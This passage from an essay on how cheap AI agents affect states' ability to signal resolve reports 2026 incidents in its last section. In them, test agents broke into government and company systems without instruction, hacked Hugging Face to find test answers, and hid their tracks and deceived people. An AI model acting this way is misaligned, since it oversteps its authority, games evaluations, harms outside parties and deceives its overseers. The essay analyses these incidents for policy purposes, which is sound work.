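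*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used data from the same site to estimate what happens when applications no longer reveal anything about ability. It modelled how employers chose workers before AI writing tools arrived, then simulated a market without that information. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. They lost almost nothing overall, because wages also fell. A government that can no longer tell resolved rivals from bluffers has no similar gain to offset its loss.

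These studies show that AI can quickly weaken a signal that was credible because it took effort, but they don't show that hostile acts between states were ever as informative as a good cover letter once was.

### When punishment is the main cost

The main objection to this argument is that a hostile act can take few resources to carry out and still bring severe punishment if the state is caught. In Case 4, agents have cut k to 0.5, as in Case 2, but the punishment is 10 instead of 1. With a 50% chance of being held responsible, the challenger faces an expected punishment of 5, or 5.5 when k is added. An unresolved challenger would lose 1.5 by bluffing, so it does nothing, and the types separate again. The resolved challenger gains 4.5, slightly more than it did before agents arrived.

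Biologists disagree about whether an animal signal counts as costly when the punishment of cheats keeps it honest. Fraser (2012) criticises those who refuse to count it. By Fraser's standard, an intrusion that takes an agent an afternoon can still be a costly signal.

AI makes a hostile act uninformative when most of the act's cost was in carrying it out, as in Case 1, where k made up 5.5 of the 6, but not when most of the cost comes from getting caught. As agents get cheaper, what an intrusion still conveys about resolve depends increasingly on the chance and severity of punishment.

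Case 4 rules out bluffing by a fairly small margin. Bluffing resumes if p falls below 0.35, which could happen if agents make acts easier to deny. It also resumes if the intrusion yields data worth more than 1.5, because the net cost then drops below 4.

Case 4 also assumes that the challenger is punished even when the target concedes. But a target that has just given up an island to avoid a war may not want to start a new quarrel over the intrusion. If it punishes the challenger only when it refuses the demand, a successful bluff reduces the challenger's payoff by only 0.5, so unresolved challengers start bluffing again. The target concedes about 61% of the time, the rate r at which 4r = 0.5 + 5(1 − r), and the resolved challenger gains about 3.7. That is much better than Case 2, but the types no longer separate. For punishment alone to separate them, it has to come from someone who isn't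 conceding, such as allies imposing sanctions, or the target has to commit to it beforehand.

### Volume, persistence and pauses

A government that finds an intruder will also ask how many other networks the intruder has entered, how long it has been there, and whether it has stopped. The answers used to be evidence of how much the state behind the intrusion cared. The reasons for thinking they are now weaker evidence come from theory, not from studies of how governments interpret them.

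**Volume.** If one intrusion no longer proves resolve, a resolved state can carry out more of them. In Case 2, five intrusions at a cost of 1 each would total 5, more than the 4 a bluffer would accept. But agents can reuse the same tools and need little supervision, so each further intrusion costs less than the first. If the first cost 1 and each further one cost 0.1, the state would need 32 intrusions to push the total above 4. A state that could once show its resolve with a single break-in would now need a large campaign, which does more harm and is more likely to cross a line the target considers serious.

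Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, finds similar inflation in a model of job applicants. When AI makes it easier for weak applicants to imitate strong ones, the strong ones have to produce more impressive work to stand out. Employers may still be able to tell them apart, but the extra effort can outweigh everything AI saved. If standing out takes more effort than recognition is worth, strong and weak applicants can end up submitting the same work.

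The choice of targets also used to show what a state wanted most, because experts trying to break into one ministry could not work on another at the same time. Yoder describes a model by Robert Trager in which a state says which of two disputes matters more to it. The statement takes no resources to make, but it is still believable because the state gives up its chance of getting its way in the other dispute. A state with enough AI agents can probe every target at once, so it doesn't have to choose among them.

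Persistence is weaker evidence of a state's interest when an AI agent does the work. Ten experts who each work 2,000 hours a year at $100 an hour cost $2 million a year, and a state that keeps paying them to watch one network presumably still cares about it. Like the upkeep of Quek's nuclear base, this is an installment cost. If an agent can do the same work for a few thousand dollars, the intrusion may continue only because nobody has had a reason to switch it off. The risk of discovery still accumulates. If the defenders have a 5% chance of finding the intruder each month, they have a 46% chance of finding it within a year. A long stay in a well-guarded network is therefore still some evidence of how much risk the intruder will accept.

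A state that pauses its intrusions may be trying to reassure its rival. Patell and Guest model a state that is about to gain an overwhelming military advantage, and show how hard reassurance can be. An aggressive state has more to gain than a peaceful one from appearing harmless, because it can exploit its rival later. So if both must make the same sacrifice whatever they do afterwards, any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive state would also deter the peaceful one.

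The difficulty of restarting is more useful, because it burdens only a state that breaks the pause, which a peaceful state doesn't intend to do. Suppose an aggressive state would gain 4 if its rival relaxed during a pause. A false pause isn't worthwhile if the state has to break up a team and lose access that would use up 5.5 to rebuild, but it becomes worthwhile if agents can rebuild the access for 0.5. Pauses were therefore more credible when hacking took more resources, and agents remove some of that credibility.

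But an attacker with plenty of agents seldom has to pause because its people are overstretched. A pause is therefore more likely to be deliberate, although the attacker may not be sincere.

### Limits of the model

Bluffing happens in Case 2 partly because the intrusion has a fixed cost. In Fearon's 1997 models, leaders choose how large a signal to send, and they never bluff. If the resolved challenger in Case 2 could visibly spend slightly more than another 3, no bluffer would match it, and the target could tell the types apart. But the extra spending would be hard to show, because the target sees the intrusion and not the budget. Bluffing is also possible in some richer models. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) finds that it can happen when mobilising both costs money and improves the chances of winning.

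Real states also differ by degree and deal with each other more than once. A state caught bluffing may find it harder to make other governments believe its next threat, which gives it another reason not to bluff. States can also change their minds. In Case 1 the target concedes because it is sure that the challenger will fight. If it thought the challenger was more likely than not to back down, it would refuse, however much the challenger had spent.

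The model also has other equilibria, meaning combinations of behaviour in which no state gains by changing course alone. In both Case 1 and Case 2, the target might ignore all intrusions, so nobody would carry them out. Economists often judge whether such an outcome is reasonable by using the intuitive criterion, which Wolitzky explains. Under this criterion, the target should attribute an unexpected act only to types that could gain from it. In Case 1 only a resolved challenger could gain, so the target should take an unexpected intrusion as a sign of resolve, which rules out the outcome in which it ignores intrusions. In Case 2 an unresolved challenger could gain as well, so the criterion does not rule that outcome out. Cheaper acts therefore also weaken the case for expecting intrusions to convey any information.

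Under a stricter test, called D1, the target attributes an unexpected intrusion to the type of challenger that would risk it for the smallest chance of a concession. In Case 2, breaking in is worthwhile for a resolved challenger if the chance is at least 10%, but an unresolved one needs 25%. The target should therefore treat the intrusion as a sign of resolve, which rules out ignoring it.

But D1 gives an odd result in Case 3, where holding back means giving up a profit of 0.5. A resolved challenger would hold back for a 5% chance of a concession, while an unresolved one would need a 12.5% chance. D1 therefore implies that the target should take the absence of an intrusion as a sign of resolve. Few governments are likely to read it that way, and a government that detected no intrusion could not be sure that none had happened.

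Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that the target knows what the act cost. Suppose agents have cut the cost to 1 but the target still thinks it is 6. The target takes every intrusion as a sign that the challenger is resolved, so every unresolved challenger bluffs and gains 3. The target gives up the island every time and loses 5 on average, compared with only 3 if it had ignored intrusions.

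The opposite mistake can start a war. If the intrusion really did cost 6 but the target assumes that agents did it for much less, the target may refuse the demands of a challenger that is ready to fight. On Freelancer.com, the value of tailored letters fell more among employers who had hired recently, perhaps because they knew the applicants well enough to notice the change. Governments have far fewer cases to learn from than these employers do.

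## Did cyber operations and drones ever signal resolve?

If remote hostile acts never conveyed much resolve, AI agents can't weaken that signal much. Governments have hacked their rivals for a quarter of a century, which gives some evidence of whether such acts convey resolve. Drones give more evidence, because they are the best-studied weapon that doesn't put the attacker's own people at risk.

### Why hacking makes a poor threat

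In *The Hacker and the State*, the cybersecurity scholar Ben Buchanan compares international politics to poker, where players can signal by hinting at their cards to influence how others bet, or shape the game by stacking the deck or stealing a card. He argues that cyber operations are far better for shaping than for signaling. For example, a government that steals the plans for a fighter jet benefits from them regardless of what its rival concludes about its resolve.

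Hacking is hard to use as a signal because it depends on secrecy. A state can parade a tank division at the border and still have the division afterwards. But suppose it has hidden access to the computers that run a rival's ports, and threatens to shut the ports unless the rival gives way. To be believed, it has to offer some proof, perhaps by naming the system or stopping the cranes for an hour. The defenders then know where to look and may close the hole. Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, notes in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Exploring the Cyber Dimension of the Current U.S.-Iran Crisis* that this is why American officials have nearly always acknowledged cyber operations only after carrying them out. A vague threat protects the access, but it isn't credible because a government with no access can make the same threat.

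States face a similar trade-off with other secret weapons. According to *Conceal or Reveal*, an article in *International Security*, they are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they could duplicate it and the rival has few ways to counter it. Access to a network usually doesn't meet the second condition, because defenders who learn of a flaw can often fix it. AI agents could help with the first by quickly finding another way in, which would let an attacker give up one as a demonstration. However, the rival cannot check that a replacement exists, and agents have not made access to well-guarded networks easy to replace.

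So even agents that could run whole campaigns by themselves would probably change little here. They would let a state threaten more damage, but the state still could not prove that they were in place without helping the rival remove them. A rival that believed in the capability might still doubt that the state would risk retaliation by using it. The same difficulty affects mutual assured AI malfunction, a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which states deter each other from seeking a monopoly on advanced AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. A government can't easily verify that its rival could carry out such sabotage on demand.

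States can partly overcome the secrecy problem by talking publicly about their operations. Before the 2020 US election, officials told the *Washington Post* that they were developing ways to target senior Russian leaders if Moscow interfered. Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops* (2020) calls this tying hands, because an administration that announced such a threat would lose credibility by dropping it. The threat is credible because the commitment is public, and AI agents don't make breaking such a commitment less embarrassing.

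In theory, an unverifiable signal can also deter. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (2022) models a defender that hints at its ability to retaliate but can't be sure who attacked it. In some equilibria the hints deter the attacker. In another, the defender uses them to lure the attacker into attacking more, and gains from doing so.

### How often rivals gave way

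Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen tried to count how often cyber operations produced political results. Their data, published in the Cato Institute's *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, cover 272 documented operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. They counted a state's whole effort against a politically significant target as one operation, which could include thousands of separate incidents. They sorted the operations into disruption (such as flooding a website with traffic), espionage, and degradation (damaging or destroying part of a network). About 15% were degradation.

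Only 11 of the 272 operations, or 4%, seem to have won even a temporary concession. Most of these were counterespionage operations that the United States ran for years, usually against China or Russia. In all 11 cases the state also used other pressure, such as sanctions, negotiations or military threats.

The 4% figure counts every operation, including spying and others in which the attacker wanted no concession, so it does not measure how often a rival believed a hack that was meant as a signal. It also leaves out operations that never became public. But if hacking had been a strong signal of resolve, one would expect at least a few clear cases in which it won a concession without other pressure, and Valeriano and Jensen found none.

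Few governments treated a hack as a reason to escalate. Valeriano and Jensen found that only 89 of the operations (33%) drew a cyber response within a year, and 54 of those responses were at the lowest level, such as defacing websites. The United States carried out 25 of the other 35, mostly after repeated Russian and Chinese operations. Valeriano and Jensen see this as a sign of restraint, but some victims may not have known whom to blame, and others replied with sanctions or criminal charges, which are not included in the 33%.

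### Secret operations that rivals notice

Carson and Yarhi-Milo (2017), in *Covert Communication*, argue that states can signal resolve through covert action because local allies and the adversary tend to see it even when the public does not. They used declassified documents to study secret American and Soviet military aid in Angola and Afghanistan during the Cold War. Adversaries and local partners noticed the aid and drew conclusions about resolve from it.

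The aid was credible because it used up money and weapons the sender would not get back, risked a counter-move by the other superpower, and could cause political trouble at home if it came out. The authors suggest that their framework could also apply to covert cyberattacks, but their evidence comes from years of arming people who were fighting a war. An intrusion by an agent uses up much less, but it can still provoke a response, which is the punishment objection in Case 4 of the model.

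States also usually choose covert action because it demands less of them than open action. O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, found the argument persuasive overall but asked why a rival wouldn't take the less demanding choice as a sign of weakness. By O'Rourke's count, the United States attempted 66 covert regime changes during the Cold War and 6 overt ones. In some of the covert cases, open intervention was never a realistic option because it risked a world war. In others, such as Guatemala in 1954, American leaders thought an invasion was more likely to succeed but did not care enough to send troops. A rival who understood that would have been right to infer limited resolve.

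Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue that observers compare covert action with what the leader could realistically have done instead. If open war was out of the question, the alternatives were diplomacy or doing nothing, and covert action looks more determined than either. This reasoning works for arms shipments, which a half-hearted government might well have avoided, but less well for an intrusion that almost any government with a slight interest in the target could carry out.

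Keeping quiet can also convey restraint. In *Secret Wars*, Carson describes how the great powers often knew about each other's covert interventions but said nothing, so that neither side would face pressure to escalate. According to Lawfare, the cases include air battles between American and Soviet pilots during the Korean War. Carson told E-International Relations that this silence has a drawback, because a state that expects its rival to keep the secret has less reason to hold back from intervening.

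### Hacking as a sign of restraint

The features that make hacking a poor threat may make it useful for calming a crisis. In *Cyber Operations, Accommodative Signaling, and the De-Escalation of International Crises*, Lonergan and Lonergan (2022) call such acts accommodative signals, meaning that they show some resolve and some reassurance. A government under pressure to respond to an attack can hack the attacker and say that it has acted. The hack does not directly kill anyone, and the public on the other side may never learn of it, so the other government can choose not to retaliate without looking weak.

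The most discussed example began on 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone. President Trump approved airstrikes and then cancelled them. He said afterwards that a general had told him 150 people would die. News reports soon described an American cyberattack on a database that Iran used to target oil tankers. Valeriano and Jensen, in Good Authority's *How cyber operations can help manage crisis escalation with Iran*, instead describe two operations, apparently aimed at missile sites and military command systems. Unnamed officials told reporters that the cyberattack showed strength.

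The crisis did not become a war, but it is hard to say how much the hacking contributed. Iran already knew from Trump himself that he had called off an airstrike. That met two conditions for reading a mild act as restraint: a harsher option was available, and Iran knew it. Without the announcement, the hack would have been much harder to interpret. Not everything calmed down, either, as the Washington Institute's *Iran Crisis Moves into Cyberspace* cites reports that Iranian government hackers stepped up their spying on American organisations.

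In early 2024, after Iranian-backed militants killed three American soldiers with a drone, the United States bombed Iranian-linked targets in Iraq and Syria but not Iran itself. Officials told the press that it had also carried out cyber operations against Iranian targets. They had said beforehand that the response would include hacking, but gave no details. Lonergan thinks this was probably the first known case of the United States warning of a cyberattack in advance. The warning was too vague to help the defenders, but it made Iran more likely to recognise the attack as a message. This time the hacking accompanied airstrikes, so Iran could see restraint only in what the United States chose not to bomb.

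Surveys offer some support for the restraint view. Valeriano and Jensen's *De-escalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* reports that people asked to handle a crisis mostly chose cyber options to de-escalate it. Their answers show what the senders wanted, but not how a rival would have interpreted the operations. In the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises*, Michael Fischerkeller warned in 2022 that hacks intended to calm a crisis could escalate it, and that governments had no direct experience to guide them. Leaders also don't always see hacking as mild. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, when the homeland security adviser Tom Bossert argued for combining cyber operations with economic and other pressure on rival powers, Trump replied that "you and your cyber" were going to get him into a war.

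Lonergan herself applies the claim narrowly. She and Keren Yarhi-Milo argue in *Cyber Signaling and Nuclear Deterrence* that the evidence comes from crises short of war and does not carry over to nuclear ones. They wrote the piece for War on the Rocks during the first months of the war in Ukraine. To impress Russia, a hack would have to affect something that mattered to its nuclear forces, and Russia might then think an attack on those forces had begun. States have also only started to develop shared indices, in Jervis's sense, for judging intent in cyberspace.

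Officials in the same government may disagree about whether a cyber operation is a signal. Lonergan and Yarhi-Milo found that American civilian officials often describe cyber operations as messages. Chris Inglis, then the National Cyber Director, said adversaries should know that they had "just felt the hand of whomever". Military commanders more often say the purpose is to disrupt the enemy's operations. A rival could therefore read a message into an operation whose planners only wanted to take a server offline.

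### Air power and drones

A state that threatens force with aircraft risks fewer of its own people than one that threatens with an army, and drones put even fewer at risk. If risking fewer people weakens a signal, threats made with aircraft should show less resolve than threats made with armies, and threats made with drones should show the least.

Post (2019), in *Flying to Fail*, studied 210 cases of compellence, in which one state uses threats to make another change what it is doing. Post separated the military demonstrations that accompanied the threats into air, naval and land signals. Threats backed by air signals were less likely to succeed than threats backed by the alternatives. Post gives four reasons. Compared with other military signals, air mobilisations

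- take less money and put fewer people at risk,
- create lower political costs for a leader who backs down,
- do not raise the risk of a clash, and
- do little to change the balance of forces.

An intrusion by an agent shares most of these features, although it may raise the risk of a clash if it touches something vital. The analogy is also imperfect because a rival can see aircraft arrive but may never detect an intrusion. Post's cases also don't come from an experiment. States may choose aircraft when they care less about a dispute, in which case some of the failures reflect weak resolve rather than the choice of signal. But if states do choose this way, signaling theory says a target should infer weak resolve when it sees aircraft.

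The political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues more broadly that the United States no longer sacrifices much by threatening force, because it can rely on drones, private contractors or allies to do the fighting. As a result, she says, its threats no longer show much determination.

Drones also seem to make governments readier to act. Horowitz (2017) ran a survey experiment for CNAS with members of the public and foreign policy experts. Half of the respondents got scenarios with a drone, and the other half got the same scenarios with a crewed aircraft. Almost 70% were willing to send drones into contested territory, according to AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*, and support was higher than for crewed aircraft. If less committed governments will also send a drone, sending one is weaker evidence of commitment.

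Lin-Greenberg (2018), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested whether people respond differently when the other side shoots down a drone instead of a crewed aircraft. National security professionals planned a response to a crisis in which the United States loses a military aircraft. Some groups learned that the aircraft was a drone and others that it had a crew, but the scenario was otherwise identical. Groups that had lost a drone escalated less. Lin-Greenberg repeated the game with different people and checked the results with survey experiments on military officers. The study concludes that drones lead states to use force more often but help keep crises limited. In a later book, Lin-Greenberg describes drones as adding "new rungs on the escalation ladder", according to MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*.

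The Global Hawk case fits this result. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) attributes the lack of a wider war to Iran having destroyed a machine rather than killed a pilot, and Trump said that killing 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. But the loss of a crewed aircraft does not always lead to war. After Turkey shot down a Russian bomber in 2015, the attacks that followed on Turkish banks and government websites were also limited. Valeriano and Jensen treat those attacks as part of Russia's response.

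These wargames tested how a state responds to losing its own aircraft, but the concern with AI agents is mostly how the targeted state interprets the act. A government may care little when a rival blocks its agent and still be alarmed to find a rival's agent in its power grid. Poland was the targeted state in September 2025, when about twenty Russian drones entered its airspace. NATO aircraft shot some down, and Poland called for consultations with its allies but did not retaliate against Russia. The response was limited, as one might expect when no pilots were involved, but the allies disagreed publicly about Russia's intent. Polish leaders said the incursion was deliberate, while Trump said it could have been a mistake. Because this is a single case with no crewed incursion to compare it with, nobody can tell how much the use of drones affected the response or the disagreement.

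### When a cheap threat is more believable

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues for nearly the opposite of Post's conclusion. Zegart (2014) suggested that drones could make cheap signals better tools of coercion than the promise of "boots on the ground". In Roll Call's *The Drone Debate* (2015), Zegart argued that the real test of resolve is now whether a state will keep fighting, rather than whether it will start. Rivals of the United States used to count on the American public wanting its soldiers home. Drones don't create that pressure, so a threat to keep attacking for years becomes easier to believe.

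Zegart then surveyed 259 foreign military officers between 2015 and 2017, with help from two American military colleges. She asked about next-generation armed drones, which, unlike most drones of the time, would be able to survive in defended airspace. Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* reports that the officers found costly threats less credible than theory assumes. Zegart identifies three advantages of drones for coercion: a state can sustain them through a long conflict, they make precise punishment more certain, and they change how much a war costs each side.

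Foreign officers are a much better sample for this purpose than students, because advising on threats is part of their job. But they were judging hypothetical threats involving weapons that mostly did not exist yet, and officers studying in the United States may not think like the leaders Washington wants to coerce. Post's data have the opposite strengths and weaknesses, because real governments made the decisions but also chose which signals to send.

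The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because a threat can be believable without revealing resolve. In the earlier example, the island was worth 10 to a resolved challenger and 4 to an unresolved one (all figures are illustrative). If either could win it with a ground war that cost 8, only the resolved challenger would carry out a threat to invade. If either could win it with a drone campaign that cost only 2, both would carry out the threat. The target should believe the drone threat whichever type it faces, and may well give in, but it learns nothing about whether the challenger would send troops if the drones failed.

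Zegart's argument holds when the cheap weapon can badly hurt the target by itself, the target can't block it, and the dispute depends on who can hold out longer. The argument is strongest when the target can't hit back in the same way. It fails when the target can shoot the drones down or wait them out, because the dispute then depends on whether the challenger would do something more expensive.

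A state that uses AI agents might meet these conditions when it threatens to harass weakly defended companies and local governments for years. It would lose little by continuing, and its victims would struggle to keep it out. A threat against a well-guarded network still faces the secrecy problem, because the defenders learn something from each attack.

### How much agents could take away

If hacks were only weak evidence of resolve before agents arrived, making them cheaper can't remove much of their value as evidence. Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be resolved or not, and that resolved rivals hack 6 times in 10 while unresolved ones hack 5 times in 10. A hack raises its estimate that the rival is resolved from 50% to about 55%. Even if agents made both types hack equally often, the government would lose only that five-point update. These numbers are illustrative,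 but similar ones would fit the history better than Case 1 of the model, where a single intrusion settled whether the rival was resolved. The exceptions are long, expensive covert programmes like those in Angola and Afghanistan, which were stronger evidence of resolve.

AI agents may weaken signals of restraint more than signals of resolve. Suppose a government has just shot down its rival's drone, and thinks it equally likely that the rival wants to end the crisis or is planning a war. A rival that wants to end the crisis would respond with a hack and no airstrike 8 times in 10, and one planning a war would do so once in 10. After a hack and no airstrike, the government can be about 89% sure that the rival wants to end the crisis. Now suppose agents make it so easy to explore enemy defences that a rival planning a war would also begin with a hack and no airstrike 6 times in 10. After the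 same response, the government can be only about 57% sure.

There are reasons to expect a change in that direction. Hacking looked mild partly because it seldom did lasting damage, and more capable agents could do more such damage. If agents intrude constantly, a government may also fail to notice which intrusion was a reply to its own act. Valeriano and Jensen warned in 2019 that a more aggressive American cyber policy could lead other great powers to treat every intrusion, even espionage, as preparation for an attack. Large numbers of agents could have the same effect without a change in policy.

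However, much of the signal of restraint in the Iranian cases came from the United States forgoing airstrikes it could have carried out. Agents don't make an airstrike any easier to give up, so a leader who publicly cancels one can still signal restraint. Agents could weaken the part of the signal that depended on the rival recognising the hack as a deliberate and limited reply. The evidence that rivals ever recognised hacks this way comes from a few crises, most of them involving the United States and Iran. It is therefore plausible that signals of restraint will weaken more than signals of resolve, but the evidence for it is not strong.

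## Accidental agent actions and how they are read

In the cases discussed so far, a government was responsible for every hostile act, even those carried out by an agent. But agents also break into computers when nobody has told them to. Such an intrusion is not evidence of what any government wants, though the victim may have no way of knowing that.

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents they were testing had acted against outsiders in ways nobody intended. The best-documented case in which the victim was a government is Australia's.

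### What happened in Australia

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI researchers had an internal model look up how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). The model lacked the safety measures of OpenAI's public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health system.

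The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or login credentials, deleted data, or kept a way back in. Stanciuc, however, reports that the agent did take login credentials.

OpenAI had found the intrusion by 12 August, while reviewing old training and test runs. At 2.42 am on 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address where the public can report security flaws. The responsible minister said in Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* that staff check that inbox once a day and that many of the messages are hoaxes. Staff found the email the next afternoon. By 15 September the agency had confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Signals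 Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The prime minister's office heard about the intrusion nine days after the email arrived.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the intrusion public in New York on 23 September, after complaining to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He objected to both the delay and the use of a public mailbox (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). OpenAI apologised five days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026), the company had waited because it wanted to give the government a full account, and it conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

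The apology named three other agencies whose sites the agents had accessed in June. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed another on 2 October. State officials believe this intrusion also took place in June.

| Agency | What the agents reached | When OpenAI told officials |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia (Medicare statistics) | Program files, settings and a list of files | 10 September |
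| Victorian Department of Health | Survey totals | 10 September |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | System settings and logs | 18 September |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Data that appears to have been public | 24 September |
| New South Wales National Parks and Wildlife Service (fire history) | Summary fire statistics that were not public | 1 October |

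Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions a sixth Australian government site and reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised again before a parliamentary committee on 6 October. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched its records and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems.

The Medicare intrusion was the first publicly disclosed case of an agent entering a government website without human instruction, according to White, in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*. People directed the agent that helped break into Mexican government bodies around New Year.

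### When the victim finds the intruder first

Services Australia learned of the intrusion and its cause from the same email. Hugging Face, whose site AI developers use to store and share code, did not know the cause at first. In July it detected an intruder in its main systems, where the activity lasted about four and a half days. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and went public on 16 July. OpenAI did not say its own models were responsible until 21 July.

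The agents were looking for the answers to a test that OpenAI had set them. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said afterwards that on hearing of a cyberattack "we think about nation states, we think about hacker groups", not a company like OpenAI. So for at least five days, a victim had good reason to suspect governments that had nothing to do with the attack.

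Hugging Face was unusual in noticing that it had been attacked, as most of the victims did not. After that attack, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found that its models had got into the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. None of the three had detected the intrusion. The law firm Lowenstein compares the disclosures made in July and August.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, in which Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or reached restricted data. Some cases involved websites of federal, state and local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House, and judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

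A victim can mistake an accident for an attack if it finds the intruder before it learns the cause, but not if it never learns of the accident. Hugging Face found the intruder before it knew the cause, and this would probably happen more often at a well-guarded defence ministry than at a statistics office.

### How an unordered act comes to look like policy

Suppose something like the Medicare intrusion happened between two rival states. A company in state A tests an agent by asking it for a health statistic from state B. The agent doesn't find the figure on the public pages, so it gets into the server behind them, lists the files, and writes a test file. It then tries the websites of other ministries.

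B's security staff see only what the agent did on their servers. The traffic comes from a data centre in A. The list of files looks like scouting, and the test file looks like a check on whether the intruder could plant something later. Intrusions at several ministries in one month look like a campaign. The innocent explanation depends on the agent's instructions, which are in the records of a company in A.

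The staff now have to attribute the intrusion, which means establishing who carried it out and who ordered it. With enough technical evidence, investigators can often answer the first question. The second has no answer if the intrusion was an accident, because nobody ordered it, but the search may still produce a suspect. If A's government has hacked B before, it is the obvious suspect. B's leaders then ask what A wants with their health data, and an official can always suggest a reason.

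In Jervis's terms, B treats the intrusion as an index of A's intentions, but it has no link to them.

Several of the usual clues are also misleading when the intruder is an agent. Persistence normally suggests that the intruder cares about the target, but Tuquero reports that developers train some agents to be highly persistent and sometimes give them impossible tasks. Hiding normally suggests that the intruder knew it was doing wrong. AISI's agent submitted code to a public software project and, when a person challenged it, edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered taking on a new identity. But AISI could not establish when, if ever, the agent had recognised it was dealing with real people.

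Governments are not yet well organised to consider accidents. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found that Australia's procedures work well for malicious attacks but were not designed to identify accidental incidents, which it expects to see more of. The government backed the review's 18 recommendations in November (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident*).

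In Australia the confusion led officials to underreact. Services Australia's staff first handled OpenAI's email as a report of a possible software flaw. Officials were also unsure whether the incident was new, so they did not consider its wider implications early on. If staff had found the intruder themselves, with no email to explain it, they might well have overreacted.

### Malfunction, overreach and loss of control

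Lowenstein warns that treating the incidents as one problem will lead to the wrong remedies, because they had different causes. An incident's cause also affects what the victim can infer about the state the agent came from, and whether anyone can promise that it won't happen again.

A **malfunction** occurs when a tool, or the set-up around it, fails to work as its operators intended, as when a missile goes off course. The three intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July were close to malfunctions. Anthropic and a contractor had misunderstood each other and left a test environment connected to the internet, so agents doing hacking exercises reached real organisations. An accident like this suggests carelessness, and the operator can prevent a repeat by correcting the set-up.

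**Overreach** occurs when a person sets a legitimate goal and the agent pursues it by means that nobody authorised. The Medicare and Hugging Face intrusions fit this description. So does AISI's case, in which an agent that had been deliberately given internet access invented identities and tried to get real people to run malicious code. Fixing the flaw that the agent used doesn't solve the problem, because the agent may pursue its next goal the same way elsewhere.

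**Loss of control.** An agent is out of control when nobody can stop it, or when the people who started it have lost track of it. None of these incidents clearly went that far. AISI contained its agent within about an hour of its first security alert. The Hugging Face attack came closer. About 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages in a week and began picking up tasks from one another, and OpenAI took days to realise that its agents were behind the attack. But the agents were running in OpenAI's own research systems, which the company could shut down. If an agent were built on an open-weight model and running on stolen computers, there might be no owner who could shut it down.

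Retaliation can make sense after a malfunction or an overreach, because it gives the punished state a reason to make its companies more careful. It makes much less sense when nobody controls the agent. Schelling's "stop or I'll shoot" works only on someone who can stop, and a government that cannot switch off an agent cannot honestly promise that the intrusions will end.

One overreaching agent reveals almost nothing about a government's aims, but repeated accidents can reveal more. If the government knows that its companies' agents keep breaking into a neighbour's networks and does nothing about it, the neighbour can reasonably conclude that the government doesn't much mind, though not that it wants a war.

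### Why Australia blamed a company and not a country

At Albanese's press conference, a journalist reasonably asked whether a state actor was behind the intrusion. Australian ministers blamed OpenAI, however, and nobody seems to have taken the intrusions for acts of the US government. Even Xinhua, China's state news agency, attributed the breach to "an OpenAI agent" in *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), although it was mostly repeating what the ministers had said.

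The simplest reason is that OpenAI confessed. An American company whose agent had broken into a Chinese or Russian ministry would have more to lose by confessing. It might face prosecution there, and its own government might tell it to keep quiet. A confession might not help much anyway, because a state caught spying could have a company make the same confession.

Australia could also check much of the story. Its own experts examined the server, OpenAI offered supporting evidence, Altman heard the prime minister's complaint in person, and Kwon answered questions in parliament. A rival state could examine its own server too, but a company would hesitate to give a hostile intelligence service the records of an unreleased model.

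Australia is also a close ally of the United States and had little reason to expect a hostile act from it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who ran the CNAS survey on drones, says in Hall's *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* that Australia wants OpenAI in the country, "so they should be able to figure it out". Rivals, by definition, don't have such a friendly relationship to rely on.

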